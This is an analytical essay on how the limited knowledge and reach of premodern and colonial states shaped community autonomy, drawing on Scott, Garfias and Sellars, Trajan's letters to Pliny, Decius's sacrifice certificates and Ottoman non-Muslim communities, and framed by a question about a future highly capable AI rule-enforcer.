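# How the incapacity of empires protected community autonomy, and what a superintelligent enforcer would change

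## Legibility, indirect rule and why a ruler leaves a community alone

Empires have usually governed peoples who differed from their conquerors in law, language and religion. Long after the conquest, many of those peoples still married, worshipped, divided inheritances and settled quarrels by their own rules, under their own chiefs, bishops or village elders. They had autonomy in practice, whether or not any imperial law granted it. Some rulers did grant it, while others had no list of the community's members, no official within a week's ride and no clear idea of its customs.

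When a community kept its customs under an empire, the ruler may have permitted it or may not have noticed. Both cases look the same in the historical record, and the difference appears only when the ruler gets better at governing. Autonomy that the ruler permitted can survive a census or a new road, but autonomy that the ruler overlooked probably will not. The same uncertainty applies to a case that does not exist yet, an AI system far more capable than people that upholds common rules among self-governing communities and can see almost everything they do. How much such a system would change depends partly on how much of the older autonomy rested on things that rulers could not do.

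### What officials needed to know

In *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James C. Scott described the premodern state as partly blind. Its officials knew little about their subjects' wealth, harvests, whereabouts or even identities. They lacked what Scott calls legibility, the extent to which rulers can identify, count and compare the people, land and practices they govern. Many of his examples come from France, where kings and then revolutionaries worked for generations to replace local systems with uniform ones.

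Local units of measure are the fullest of these examples. In the eighteenth century a *pinte* held 0.93 litres in Paris, 1.99 at Seine-en-Montagne and 3.33 at Précy-sous-Thil, and cloth merchants used at least seventeen different lengths called the *aune*. Farmers often measured a field by the days it took to work, so a steep, stony field counted for more than a flat one of the same area. Local people understood these measures, but a royal minister could not compare grain prices in two provinces, or see a shortage coming, without asking nobles and clergy who knew the local units and had interests of their own. Scott concludes that local powers kept some of their independence because outsiders could not make sense of local practice.

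Opaque local measures protected the lords' independence from the king, but they also left villagers in the lords' power. Lords lent grain in small baskets and took repayment in large ones. The historian Witold Kula, on whom Scott relies here, estimated that the bushel in which lords collected the main feudal rent grew by a third between 1674 and 1716. Just before the Revolution, a petition from Brittany asked for "but one king, one law, one weight, and one measure". When the revolutionaries introduced the metre, they met a popular demand as well as an administrative one.

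Land posed a harder problem. Communities often did not pay the *taille*, the crown's main direct tax on land, and none paid more than a third of its assessment, according to the historian James Collins, whom Scott cites. The crown usually dealt with whole villages rather than households, and village officials had reason to understate the acreage, hide trading profits and exaggerate storm damage. The cadastral map, a scaled survey of all landholdings with a register of owners, let the state bypass these officials. It recorded a number, an area and one taxpayer for each plot, so an assessor who had never visited the village could work out what that person owed.

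Surnames let officials identify people, as the register let them identify plots. Until at least the fourteenth century most Europeans had no permanent family name, and neighbours could tell each other apart without one. *The Trouble with the View from Above*, Scott's essay for Cato Unbound, gives his best-measured example, the Florentine census of 1427. A third of households in the city declared a second name, against a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside, so surnames were rarer where the state was less present. Scott also counts a standard official language among these tools. An official who reads only French can act on a deed or a petition written in French, but where people keep their records in a dialect he has to trust an interpreter. British surveyors in Ireland in the 1830s had the same difficulty with place names, and turned *Bun na hAbhann*, Gaelic for "mouth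 of the river", into Burnfoot.

All these categories were cruder than the life they described, and enforcing them changed that life. Scott imagines a village, based on practices he had seen or read about in Southeast Asia, where families hold plots for one season and the land reverts to common use after the harvest. When a storm fells a tree, the trunk belongs to the family that planted it, the branches to the neighbours and the twigs to whichever poor villager carries them off. A land register with one column for the owner cannot record the neighbours' right to the branches. Once courts and tax offices treat the register as the truth about who owns what, that right loses its force, and over time the village comes to resemble its entry. The French tax on doors and windows, which dates from the Directory of the 1790s, had a similar effect on buildings. Assessors could estimate the size of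 a house by counting its openings from outside, so peasants built and altered their houses to have as few as possible, and their health suffered for more than a century.

### Seeing is not yet acting

Legibility is a kind of knowledge, separate from reach, which is a ruler's ability to act on what it knows and often comes later. The French revolutionary state could require the metre in courts, schools, deeds and tax codes, but shopkeepers marked the old units on their metre sticks. As late as 1828, the writer Chateaubriand joked that anyone who talked of hectares and centimetres was sure to be a prefect.

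The French land survey allows a more exact test. Degrave (2024), in *The Limits of Informational Capacity*, used the uneven progress of the Napoleonic cadastre over four decades and 2,697 cantons, and found that it had little effect on state power, including the power to tax. Places with a centrally run survey collected more tax than others, but only in the long run. A later version, *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026), suggests that unstable politics may keep the effects of such a survey local. The survey did change how people used land. It promoted public works and, Degrave found, the privatisation of communal land, so a village could lose its common even where the survey brought the state little extra tax.

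The link between what a state knows and its ability to tax looks stronger in comparisons across countries. In *No taxation without informational foundation* (2023), vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer combined cross-national statistics with histories of Argentina and Chile, and concluded that information contributes to a state's capacity to tax. But countries that keep good records tend to have other strengths too, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the records in such a comparison. Degrave's study, which looks within one country, is arguably a better guide to what a survey does by itself.

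### Ruling through other people

A ruler who lacks knowledge or reach can use indirect rule, which means governing through local leaders and institutions that keep some authority of their own. Direct rule instead relies on officials whom the central government appoints, pays and can dismiss. An indirect ruler depends on intermediaries such as chiefs, bishops or landlords, and much of their value comes from local knowledge that the central government lacks.

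Actual arrangements were more varied than these two terms. *Indirect Rule and Varieties of Governance* (Naseemullah and Staniland, 2016) sorts those of British India into several types. Under suzerain rule, in the princely states, the prince owed allegiance to the British but ran internal affairs himself. Under hybrid rule, on the north-western frontier, British political agents and tribal leaders shared the use of force under exceptional laws. Under de jure rule, elsewhere, the ordinary law applied on paper, but a landlord with armed retainers enforced his own version of it.

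John Gerring and colleagues (2011) argued in *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule* that the more centralised a subordinate society already is, the more indirectly it will be ruled, other things being equal. They tested the idea on colonial empires and present-day states. A conqueror who finds a king with courts and tax collectors can rule through them, whereas one who finds scattered villages has nobody to delegate to and must build an administration or do without. If this is right, the peoples who kept the most self-government were often the easiest to find, though what they kept may have been largely the power of their own rulers over them.

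Naseemullah and Staniland object that comparing whole countries hides the variation within each, and they put more weight on the interests of colonial officials. In their account, these were revenue, trade, the defence of frontiers and the cost of overcoming resistance. The British ruled the commercial cities directly. After four wars they left Mysore as a reduced princely state, because annexing all of it was likely to bring another costly conflict. Officials watched spending closely. Sir Hamilton Grant, governor of the North West Frontier Province, wrote in 1920 about the pay of a tribal militia that he was "averse to giving a penny more than is absolutely necessary". Differences in colonial philosophy explain less, since until 1901 a single chief commissioner governed both the settled districts of Punjab and its tribal areas by quite different methods.

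Intermediaries made a large difference to ordinary taxpayers. In 1910–11 the state took about as much revenue from Madras (64.9 million rupees), where it mostly taxed cultivators directly, as from the United Provinces (67 million), where it relied on landlords. Officials carried out 1.8 million coercive measures to recover arrears in Madras, compared with 216,000 in the United Provinces, where landlords did the rest of the pressing for payment themselves.

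The main evidence for revenue as a motive comes from Orissa, in eastern India. After 1805 the British administered roughly half of it and left the other half to tributary chiefs. In 1935 the land revenue demand was 389 rupees per square mile in the administered districts and 157 in the princely states, and Naseemullah and Staniland infer that the poorer land was not worth the cost of annexing. The inference is plausible, but the figures date from 130 years after the decision, and the two kinds of rule may have caused some of the gap. Naseemullah and Staniland do not claim that interests explain everything. They do insist that states vary in how much control they want, and they cite Slater and Kim's "standoffish state", which deliberately forgoes detailed knowledge and routine administration of part of its population.

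### Mercury and silver in colonial Mexico

Neither explanation settles what happens when a ruler can observe its subjects better but its other circumstances stay roughly the same. Francisco Garfias and Emily Sellars found a case close to this in sixteenth-century Mexico. The Spanish Crown at first governed much of the colony through the *encomienda*, a grant that entitled a conquistador or other notable to tribute and labour from the local population in return for collecting revenue, keeping order and converting the inhabitants. Grantees usually held it for life. Over time the Crown replaced these grants with *corregimientos*, districts under salaried officials whom it typically appointed for a year and could dismiss.

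In the working paper *Fiscal Legibility and State Development*, Garfias and Sellars (2021) model the choice as a problem of trust. Revenue in a district is high only if the year is good and the intermediary works hard. When revenue is low, the ruler cannot tell bad luck from idleness, and has only a signal about local conditions. The signal is right with probability *q*, which ranges from 0.5 (no better than a coin toss) to 1 (always right). If good years come with probability *p*, a ruler who dismisses intermediaries based on the signal will wrongly dismiss a hard-working one with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). If three years in five are good, for example, the chance of a wrongful dismissal is 20 per cent a year when *q* = 0.5 and 4 per cent when *q* = 0.9. Replacing people is expensive, so below some threshold of *q* the ruler does better to let the intermediary keep his post and a generous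 share of the revenue. Above the threshold, a credible threat of dismissal lets the ruler pay him less and control him more.

In the 1550s refiners in Mexico adopted the patio process, which uses mercury to extract silver from ore. It took roughly a pound of mercury to produce each mark (a unit of weight) of silver. Mexico had no significant mercury mines, and from 1559 the Crown held a monopoly on the supply. Royal officials could therefore check the silver a refiner declared against the mercury he had bought, and could follow a mining district's booms and slumps from a distance.

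Garfias and Sellars compared districts with and without mines, before and after the patio process was introduced, using records for 144 districts in each decade from 1520 to 1650. Before its introduction, the two groups did not clearly differ in how they moved towards direct rule. Afterwards, the share of holdings under direct rule rose by 13 to 15 percentage points more in the mining districts.

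The process also made poor ore worth refining, so the Crown may have imposed direct rule simply because silver had become more profitable. Garfias and Sellars had no district figures for silver profits to rule this out, so they looked at cochineal, a valuable red dye whose European price tripled between 1580 and 1620 while its production became no easier to observe. Districts that produced it did not move faster to direct rule. This is good evidence against a pure profit motive, although a dye boom a generation later is an imperfect substitute for a silver boom. The process also seems to have had a larger effect far from Mexico City, where the Crown had known least beforehand, but this result is weaker in models with more controls.

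The change then reinforced itself, because a ruler who supervises officials can use every improvement in information, while one who pays an intermediary to leave him in peace has little use for knowing more about that intermediary. Garfias and Sellars report in a summary of their 2024 article, *Fiscal legibility and state development*, that the Crown later placed more post offices in the affected areas.

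These figures measure the autonomy of the grantees. The share of holdings under direct rule does not show whether an Indigenous town had more or less room to live by its own rules under a royal official than under an encomendero. An intermediary can lose his independence without the community losing its own.

### Incapacity, indifference and restraint

A ruler may leave a community alone only because it lacks the capacity to interfere. It would interfere if it could see what the community was doing and act on it with an effort it considered worthwhile. Differences that survive for this reason are a form of incidental pluralism, since nobody decided to allow them. The French crown's dealings with villages that hid their acreage are a good example.

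A ruler who has nothing to gain from conformity may also leave a community alone out of indifference. Scott allows for this when he writes that the limits of official knowledge were a question of purpose as well as capacity. Until the nineteenth century, officials mostly wanted taxes, recruits and quiet, and did not care how a village divided a fallen tree.

A ruler exercises chosen restraint when it could look or act but decides not to, on principle or by agreement. Clear cases are hard to find because a ruler too weak to interfere can easily present its weakness as tolerance. Such a ruler gives up nothing by keeping a promise not to interfere, so its conduct is poor evidence of what it will do when keeping the promise requires a sacrifice.

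One way to tell these reasons apart in a given empire is to ask whether the autonomy would have survived if the ruler could easily have monitored the community and intervened in it. Autonomy based on restraint would have survived for as long as the ruler or its successors stood by the decision, but autonomy based on incapacity would not. Where the ruler was indifferent, the answer depends on how complete the indifference was. The British seem hardly to have cared about the revenue of upland Orissa, but on Naseemullah and Staniland's account they left the chiefs in place because the extra revenue would not cover the cost of administration. If administration had cost nothing, even a small revenue would have been worth collecting. Much of what looks like indifference may be incapacity of this sort, in which the ruler has some interest in governing directly but not enough to justify the expense.

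Nobody can run the test directly. The nearest substitute is a case where a ruler became better able to monitor or control a community while the ruler's aims stayed much the same, as in the Mexican mining districts. Even then, the aims may change as the ruler finds new uses for what it learns. Scott notes that the simplifications that served taxation and conscription also made public-health measures, political surveillance and poor relief possible.

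### An illustration with ten communities

The following numbers are invented, and serve only to show how the costs combine. Let *v* be the value to the ruler of making a community conform, *m* the cost of detecting what it does, *e* the cost of enforcement and *r* the cost of the resistance that the ruler expects. The ruler intervenes when

*v* > *m* + *e* + *r*.

Suppose ten communities have values of *v* from 1 to 10, with *m* = 4, *e* = 2 and *r* = 1. The total cost is 7, so the ruler disturbs only the three communities where *v* is 8, 9 or 10. The table shows what happens as each cost falls to zero in turn.

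| Costs that have fallen to zero | Remaining cost | Communities disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 3 |
| Detection | 3 | 7 |
| Detection and enforcement | 1 | 9 |
| Detection, enforcement and resistance | 0 | 10 |

A community with *v* = 0 is safe in every row, and it is the only kind that passes the test through the ruler's indifference alone. A community with *v* = 1 looks almost the same from outside, and as long as governing is expensive, its members cannot tell that their position is different.

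The decline is gradual here because the values are evenly spread. If all ten communities had *v* = 5, the ruler would disturb none of them at the original costs and all of them once detection became free, and no one could have predicted the change from a long record of peace.

Each cost has some counterpart in the historical evidence. Mercury lowered *m* in the Mexican mining districts. For *r*, *From Conquest to Centralization* (Garfias and Sellars 2017), an earlier study of the same colony, linked the move to direct rule to a falling threat of rebellion during the population collapse of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. The inequality still leaves out a good deal. It assumes that the ruler knows *v* before investigating what the community does, and it treats the costs as independent, although better detection may well reduce resistance by exposing its organisers. It also has no term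 for restraint. A ruler bound by its own decision may hold back even where the inequality implies it should act, and how long it continues to do so depends on institutions, which the cost figures don't measure.

### Neutral rules

A ruler may also disturb a community without having it in mind. A rule that is neutral in its wording, naming no community and applying to all, can still have very unequal effects, because communities differ in how much of their life it touches.

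Scott gives the example of a draft French rural code from 1803–07, which would have abolished most customary rights, such as common pasture and free passage over other people's land, in favour of private property and freedom of contract. The draft singled out no village, but landowners with large fields stood to gain from it, and families who grazed their animals on other people's land after the harvest stood to lose part of their living. Many revolutionaries blocked it because they feared that big landholders would use its even-handed terms to bring back feudal subordination.

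A deputy named Lalouette then proposed the reverse: collecting every local practice in France, classifying them all and giving them the force of law. But practices varied from farm to farm and from year to year, so somebody had to choose which version to write down, and local notables were well placed to have theirs chosen. Centralisers also saw the plan as a threat to the single, legible system of property they wanted. Parliament never enacted either proposal. Codifying custom would have fixed some customs and extinguished others, so a ruler could not avoid unequal effects simply by giving up neutral wording. Neutral rules were not always against ordinary people's interests either, and the Breton petitioners had asked for one law and one measure.

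In the illustration, a neutral rule can raise *v*. A ruler may not care how a particular village grazes its animals, but if it wants everybody to obey a rural code that forbids that grazing, it gains something by stopping it. With few inspectors, much forbidden conduct continues. This enforcement gap, the difference between the conduct a rule forbids and the conduct officials detect and stop, largely hides the rule's unequal effects. When the gap closes, a village that depends on its common land bears the full effect of a rule that its neighbours may hardly notice.

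## The Roman Empire and the Christians who were not to be sought out

In its first three centuries the Roman Empire governed with very few people. Garnsey and Saller, in *Government without Bureaucracy in the Roman Empire*, count about 350 officials of elite rank in Rome, Italy and some forty provinces in the early third century. Historians often put the population at 50 to 60 million, which would mean one such official for every 140,000 to 170,000 inhabitants. The count leaves out soldiers and the emperor's slaves and freedmen, who kept the accounts. Even so, Garnsey and Saller think the Chinese empire employed perhaps twenty times as many functionaries in proportion.

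A governor of senatorial rank typically brought one junior magistrate to handle finance, a few friends as advisers and a small staff of freedmen and slaves. The historian Stephen Mitchell concluded that officials and soldiers in Roman Asia, in what is now western Turkey, were never active far beyond the main roads. According to the Bryn Mawr Classical Review, he also found that villages usually approached the governor through a religious leader, a landowner or a nearby city.

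Cities did most of the remaining work of governing. A city in the Roman sense had a council, magistrates and a rural territory that it governed. It collected the empire's taxes, supplied recruits and kept order where no soldiers were stationed. It also repaired its own aqueducts and staged its own religious festivals. Rich residents supported much of this through liturgies, which were compulsory services in money or work, and in return they dominated local politics. City rule could be hard on the villages under it. When the people of Orcistus, in central Asia Minor, asked the emperor Constantine to make their town a city, they complained that neighbouring Nacola ruled them oppressively.

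Garnsey and Saller explain the small number of officials mainly by the government's aims. It wanted order and taxes, and emperors had little interest in changing how their subjects lived. But so few officials could not have changed much anyway, and the government's ordinary conduct doesn't show whether the lack of interest or the lack of officials mattered more. The treatment of Christians is more informative, because in that case an emperor had to say what he wanted.

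### Pliny's question and Trajan's answer

Around 112, when Pliny the Younger governed Bithynia and Pontus, on the southern shore of the Black Sea, informers began denouncing people to him as Christians. He had never attended a trial of Christians, so he wrote to the emperor Trajan for guidance. Fordham's Medieval Sourcebook includes a translation of his letter and the reply, titled *Pliny on the Christians*.

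Pliny had already started trying people accused of being Christians. He asked them whether they were Christians, and if they said yes he asked twice more, threatening punishment. He ordered the execution of those who persisted, except for Roman citizens, whom he sent to Rome. He thought their obstinacy deserved punishment whatever their creed. He seems to have had no statute to apply. Millar, in *Imperial Cult and Persecutions*, finds no good evidence of any general law against Christianity before the middle of the third century, which suggests that Pliny relied on his wide discretion as governor.

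The trials led to more accusations, including an unsigned list of many names. Pliny released anyone who denied being a Christian and proved it by calling on the gods, offering incense and wine to the emperor's image and cursing Christ. Others admitted that they had once been Christians but said they had stopped, some as long as twenty-five years before. They said they used to meet before dawn to sing a hymn and swear not to steal, defraud or commit adultery, and then meet again later for an ordinary meal. To check this account, Pliny had two enslaved women, whom the Christians called deaconesses, tortured, but he found only what he called a "depraved, excessive superstition".

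Pliny then stopped the investigation and asked Trajan whether to treat the young differently from adults, whether to pardon those who repented, and whether to punish people for the name of Christian alone or only for crimes that went with it. He stressed that many people were involved, of every age and rank, in the towns, villages and farms.

Trajan replied that no general rule was possible, and he did not mention age. He told Pliny not to search for Christians, but to punish them if somebody accused them and proved the charge. Anyone who denied being a Christian and showed it by worshipping the gods would go free, whatever their past. Trajan also barred anonymous accusations from any prosecution, because they set a dangerous precedent and were "out of keeping with the spirit of our age".

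The reply in effect allowed a governor to act only on a named complaint, but it left the penalty unchanged. This combination is odd, because if being a Christian deserved death, the governor should have looked for Christians, and if it did not, he should not have executed the ones somebody happened to report.

Incapacity probably explains part of Trajan's policy. Pliny believed that Christianity had spread into the countryside, and he had far too few staff to search farms and villages. Trajan's rejection of the unsigned list is harder to explain this way, because somebody else had already gathered the names and Pliny had questioned people on the list. Trajan was in effect telling him to give up information he already had, which is about as close as the exchange comes to chosen restraint. The rule was also easy to keep, since accusations had multiplied as soon as the trials became known, and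 a governor who accepted unsigned lists might have spent his whole term on other people's feuds.

Trajan approved of Pliny's punishment of Christians who refused to recant, but he seems to have cared little about what Christians believed in private. One public act of worship was enough for a pardon, and nothing in the letters provides for checking on the person afterwards.

Christians' safety now depended a good deal on their neighbours. The church historian Eusebius, whose account SermonIndex reproduces, wrote that Trajan's answer checked the persecution to some degree but left plenty of pretexts for people who wanted to harm Christians. Sometimes the populace and sometimes local rulers plotted against them, and many died in local persecutions. A Christian on good terms with everyone in town could live undisturbed for decades, but a quarrel over a debt or an inheritance could lead a neighbour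 to accuse him, even if no official was looking for Christians.

### The fire company at Nicomedia

Trajan could be strict with groups that he did consider dangerous. After a fire destroyed houses and public buildings in Nicomedia, one of the main cities of Bithynia, Pliny proposed a company of about 150 firemen. He promised to admit only genuine firemen and said so small a group would be easy to watch. Trajan refused in a letter that Fordham also gives in translation. He wrote that factions troubled the cities of Bithynia and that such associations would soon turn into dangerous secret societies, whatever their name or purpose. He told Pliny to provide equipment instead and encourage property owners to use it.

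The firemen would have been far easier to observe than the Christians, and Trajan still turned them down. His decision therefore depended more on what he considered a threat than on what he could observe. But refusing a request took only a letter, whereas finding Christians on remote farms would have taken men and time. The refusal is thus better evidence of his willingness to interfere than of his ability to do so.

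The refusal is also poor evidence of normal Roman practice. The inventory Ancient Associations cautions that it was not a general or lasting ban, and Trajan acknowledged that similar fire companies existed elsewhere. Pliny was a special envoy to a province with a reputation for corruption and disorder. According to Garnsey and Saller, his instructions ranged from inspecting city accounts to suppressing associations that might become subversive, and an ordinary governor would probably not have received such detailed orders.

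The instruction about associations affected Christians too. The former believers told Pliny that they had given up their shared meals after he published an edict against political associations. They had reason to appear obedient, but if they were telling the truth, a ban on political clubs had changed Christian practice before anyone tried to identify the Christians. Garnsey and Saller describe the trials as an unintended consequence of that clause in the edict.

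### Decius's order and the certificates

Persecution remained local and irregular until the middle of the third century. In late 249 or the first days of 250, the new emperor Decius ordered the inhabitants of the empire to sacrifice to the gods. No copy of his edict survives, but historians know of it from Christian writers and from papyrus certificates that people in Egypt obtained to prove they had complied.

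Cromwell (2019), in *Imperial Decrees, Animal Sacrifices, and Christian Persecution*, quotes a certificate of sacrifice dated 17 June 250, which belonged to Aurelius Sakis, who lived in the Egyptian village of Theadelphia. He tells the officials in charge of the sacrifices that he and his children, Aion and Heras, have always sacrificed to the gods, and have now sacrificed, poured a libation and eaten some of the offering in the officials' presence. He asks them to sign. Below this, the officials reply, "We, Aurelius Serenus and Aurelius Hermas, saw you sacrificing."

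*On the Form and Content of the Certificates of Pagan Sacrifice* (Schubert, 2016) examines how people produced the 46 known certificates. Thirty-four come from Theadelphia, and those with a legible date belong to June and July 250. Professional scribes wrote the declarations in advance and left a gap above the date. Another writer, probably the commissioners' assistant, filled in the statement that the two commissioners had witnessed the sacrifice. Hermas, probably a village official, then signed in large, laborious letters and shortened his name, though he did not sign some sheets. Schubert thinks the Theadelphia group was the official file, because it includes two copies for the same woman, Aurelia Charis. Practice varied between places, and at Narmouthis six commissioners each signed a single certificate.

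A certificate from Ptolemais Euergetis, the capital of the same district, is numbered 433 at the top. This was apparently its place in a roll of certificates that clerks had glued together, so at least 433 people or households in that town had gone through the procedure. The certificate belonged to Aurelia Ammonous, a priestess of the crocodile god Petesouchos.

### A general duty or a law against Christians

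*The Decree of Decius and the Religion of Empire* (Rives, 1999) argues that Decius's order was a general religious duty and an important innovation in Roman religion. Christian writers who lived through these events had instead described them as a persecution, and historians accepted that description for centuries. Before the order, cities had largely handled public worship, sacrificing on behalf of everyone, and a person with no interest in a festival could stay at home. Decius made each individual or household responsible for an act of worship and had officials record it, much as they recorded a tax payment.

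On this reading, performing the sacrifice mattered and which god received it made little difference. The certificates mention only "the gods". Rives cites the account of the martyr Pionius of Smyrna, in which an exasperated governor asks Pionius whether he is looking to the air and tells him to sacrifice to that.

Paul Keresztes defended the older view that Decius was targeting Christians, and he wanted historians to interpret the papyri in light of the Christian writers rather than the reverse. Robin Lane Fox doubted that every citizen could have gone through the procedure, because it would have been extremely difficult to administer, and thought officials required it of only a small fraction of the population. Both suggested that the priestess might have been a secret or former Christian, or had Christian relatives.

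Rives allows that this cannot be excluded but calls it strained. Schubert adds that Ptolemais Euergetis is unlikely to have had hundreds of Christians, since they left few other traces there at so early a date. The paperwork was also feasible, because Roman officials in Egypt already collected a written return from every household at each census, and village scribes knew how to follow a standard form. The papyri are therefore strong evidence that the order was general, at least in Egypt, but they do not show why Decius issued it. Schubert reports broad agreement that Decius was not targeting Christians in particular, but that he must have known how deeply the order would disturb them.

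Decius's edict was probably close to neutral in its wording. A priestess of Petesouchos could satisfy it with a routine act, but a Christian could satisfy it only by doing what Pliny had used as proof that a person was not a Christian. Trajan had reserved that test for the accused, and Decius in effect extended it to everyone. Officials no longer needed an informer, or even needed to care who was a Christian, because each household had to come forward with its own proof and find a scribe to write it. They could identify those who had stayed away by comparing the certificates with the census lists.

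The ritual left little room for compromise. Schubert points out that a reluctant person could stand at the back during a sacrifice, but swallowing the meat required direct participation. Pionius refused and waited in prison until the governor arrived and sentenced him to be burned alive.

Jews were probably exempt from sacrificing. Rives infers this because no source mentions a Jew who had to sacrifice. An exemption would also fit a long Roman practice of making allowances for Jewish ancestral custom. If he is right, Roman officials were able to accommodate a minority that would not worship their gods, and the burden on Christians came partly from a decision not to extend the same allowance to them.

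### Where the order fell short

Even this operation had gaps. A man could sacrifice on behalf of his whole family, and Cyprian, then bishop of Carthage, knew of some who had done so to spare their relatives. He also wrote about Christians who had bought certificates without sacrificing. Keresztes thought that officials deliberately offered false certificates to demoralise the church, but Rives finds it hard to believe that Decius knew enough about Christian doctrine to plan this. Bribery is a simpler explanation. The certificates let anyone who inspected them check compliance, but the emperor had to rely on village officials to issue them honestly.

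The timing is also puzzling, because Christian tradition dates the deaths of the bishops of Rome and Antioch under the order to late January 250, but the Egyptian certificates begin only in June. Cromwell suggests that the order may have been slow to reach Egypt, or that many people had ignored it and officials responded with closer checks. The second explanation is perhaps more likely, since five more months seems a long time for the order to reach Egypt if it was already in Antioch by January. But an earlier round of sacrifices without certificates would also explain why the certificates begin in June.

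Egypt was the easiest province in which to run such a scheme, because the Romans had inherited an elaborate bureaucracy there from its previous rulers, the Ptolemies. Graeme Clarke, whom Schubert cites, suspects that Decius gave little thought to how anyone would carry out the order in the backwoods of Britain. Certificates also existed in Rome and North Africa, but no comparable collection survives to show how thorough officials were in other provinces.

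After the summer of 250 the campaign faded, apparently without a formal amnesty, and Decius died in June 251. Schubert blames the short reign and regards the certificates as evidence of an effective administration. That seems fair for Egyptian villages. But each certificate covered a single day, and an emperor who wanted lasting conformity would have had to repeat the exercise year after year, against people who by then knew whom to pay. The Roman state could reach deep into a village for a few weeks, at least in Egypt, but most of the time it kept to Trajan's more modest practice.

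Valerian resumed persecution in 257 and Diocletian in 303, this time with measures openly directed at Christians, which under Diocletian included confiscation and arrest. The later empire also built the administration the early one had lacked, with full-time salaried officials in regional hierarchies, as *The Late Roman Empire Was before All Things a Bureaucratic State* (2016) describes. We don't know how Christians would have fared if hostile emperors had controlled that bureaucracy for a century, because Constantine moved from tolerating Christianity to adopting it. The Christians' later safety owed more to this change in the ruler's aims than to any limit on what he could see or do.

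## The Ottoman Empire before and after legal equality

The Ottomans took Constantinople in 1453, and within a century they ruled Christians and Jews from Hungary to Iraq. Islamic law already recognized Christians and Jews as protected subjects, provided they accepted Muslim rule and paid special taxes, so the sultans did not have to decide, as Trajan did, whether being a Christian deserved death.

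Under that protection they ran many of their own affairs. Antaramian's *Brokers of Faith, Brokers of Empire* describes clergy who recorded baptisms, blessed marriages and approved inheritances under their own religious law. Communities had their own schools and charities. Bishops paid the treasury for their charters of appointment, which entitled them to collect money from their congregations. Community leaders often divided the tax bill among households. Clergy could also call on the state's force. A rabbi could ask the government to enforce Jewish dietary law, and an Armenian priest might use the local jail to make people keep the Lenten fast.

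The terms were unequal. Non-Muslims could not bear arms or serve in the army, had to dress differently from Muslims and needed permission to build a church. Islamic courts would not normally accept a Christian's testimony against a Muslim, but they were open to non-Muslims. Many used them against their clergy's wishes when the Islamic rule on divorce or inheritance suited them better, so a bishop had less authority over marriage than his charter implied.

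### The millet system and its critics

For much of the twentieth century historians described all this as the "millet system", from an Ottoman Turkish word that could mean a religion or a people. Alford Carleton proposed the idea in 1937, and H.A.R. Gibb and Harold Bowen popularised it in 1957. By their account, Sultan Mehmed II put the Orthodox bishop Gennadios in charge of the empire's Orthodox Christians soon after the conquest, and later called the Armenian bishop Hovakim from Bursa to preside over the Armenians. The Jews had a chief rabbi. They held that these three communities governed themselves, each under a head in the capital, and that the arrangement lasted with little change into the twentieth century.

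Benjamin Braude attacked this account in 1982 in a chapter called "Foundation Myths of the Millet System". According to Antaramian, Braude showed that clergymen had forged many of the supposed founding documents in the early nineteenth century, to create precedents for powers they hoped to claim as the empire began to reform. Later research found that a community's rights usually came from a particular negotiation between a clergyman and the government, and differed from place to place.

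In *Burying the Millet System* (2025), the historian Masayuki Ueno argued for abandoning the concept of a millet system. He divides Ottoman policy into three stages. Until the late seventeenth century, the government mainly wanted money from the churches and had no particular wish to strengthen their leaders. It then built up the Orthodox and Armenian patriarchates in Istanbul so that they would stop Catholic missionaries from converting their members. From the mid-nineteenth century, it saw the clergy as a danger, because their grievances could give a foreign power a pretext to intervene, and it tried to limit their influence.

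Even the word *millet* has a shorter history than the theory assumed. According to a summary by Osaka Metropolitan University (2026), Ueno has since found that Ottoman documents used it for non-Muslim groups more often from about 1805. He attributes the change to non-Muslims, who had noticed that the word had come to mean a modern nation.

If Carleton was right, the nineteenth-century reformers took away a four-century-old autonomy. But if Braude and Ueno are right, the reforms helped to create some of the powers that the clergy defended as ancient, and those powers were only a few decades old. The evidence favours Carleton's critics for the early centuries, but something like his system did exist by the 1830s, and Ueno himself treats the 1820s as an important stage in its making.

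### Toleration as a way of ruling

In *The Ottoman Millet System*, the sociologist Karen Barkey and George Gavrilis argue that Ottoman rulers knew they could not make so many peoples alike and thought it unwise to try. The rulers bargained separately with the heads of communities, giving the communities autonomy while keeping them under the state's control. Because minorities lived scattered among Muslims, the autonomy applied to persons rather than to a territory. Barkey's chapter on Ottoman toleration in *Maintaining Empire* (2008) opens with Locke and Voltaire, who both held up Constantinople as a lesson to quarrelling Christians in Europe, but her own explanation has little to do with broad-mindedness.

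Barkey also stresses brokers, people who gain power by connecting groups that would otherwise have little contact. Antaramian applies the idea to the Armenian clergy, who linked merchants, bankers, tax collectors and Muslim notables across the provinces. A state that depended on such connections had to share authority with the people who maintained them.

The rival explanation is that the administration was too weak to do anything else. The two explanations overlap, since Antaramian notes that the early Ottomans preferred to use local elites and their knowledge partly because direct rule would have been more expensive. But if the state left tasks to the clergy only because it lacked officials, officials should have taken over those tasks once governing became cheaper, whereas a policy of toleration should have continued.

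Non-Muslim worship survived each improvement in the Ottoman state's knowledge of its population, but those improvements threatened the clergy's role in paperwork. The government lifted the restrictions on new churches in 1856, after a quarter of a century of counting the population. *In Pursuit of Laicized Urban Administration* (Ueno 2022) quotes an 1888 report by Mustafa Ziver, who had handled relations with the non-Muslim clergy since 1870. Ziver explained that the clergy had begun issuing identity certificates when the state had no municipality or census and had to ask the churches what they knew about Christians. Since the state now had both, he wanted to take the task away from the clergy.

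Barkey's account also fits the limits of toleration. The government cared little how an Armenian priest conducted a wedding, but from the late seventeenth century it forbade its subjects to convert to Catholicism, which it associated with foreign powers. In 1828 it expelled thousands of Armenian Catholics from Istanbul. To find them it had to ask the Armenian patriarch for a list, so it needed an intermediary even when it was determined to interfere.

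### Counting people through their clergy

The surveillance began in 1821, eighteen years before the edict with which accounts of the reforms usually begin. In March of that year Greeks rose against the empire, and the government of Mahmud II feared that Istanbul's Orthodox Christians, more than a fifth of the city's population, would join them. *Purifying Istanbul* (Ueno, 2025) describes the registers that officials then compiled. In April these recorded little more than where each man lived and who would stand surety for him. By the autumn clerks were listing men individually with their place of origin, occupation and marital status, and in two registers also with their height, eye colour and facial hair.

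In November 1821 the government forbade anyone of any religion to enter or leave the city without an internal passport. Muslim judges issued the passports, but they did not know the Christians who applied, and some Greeks from rebel areas got passports. From 1824 Orthodox and Armenian applicants first had to get a certificate of identity from their patriarchate.

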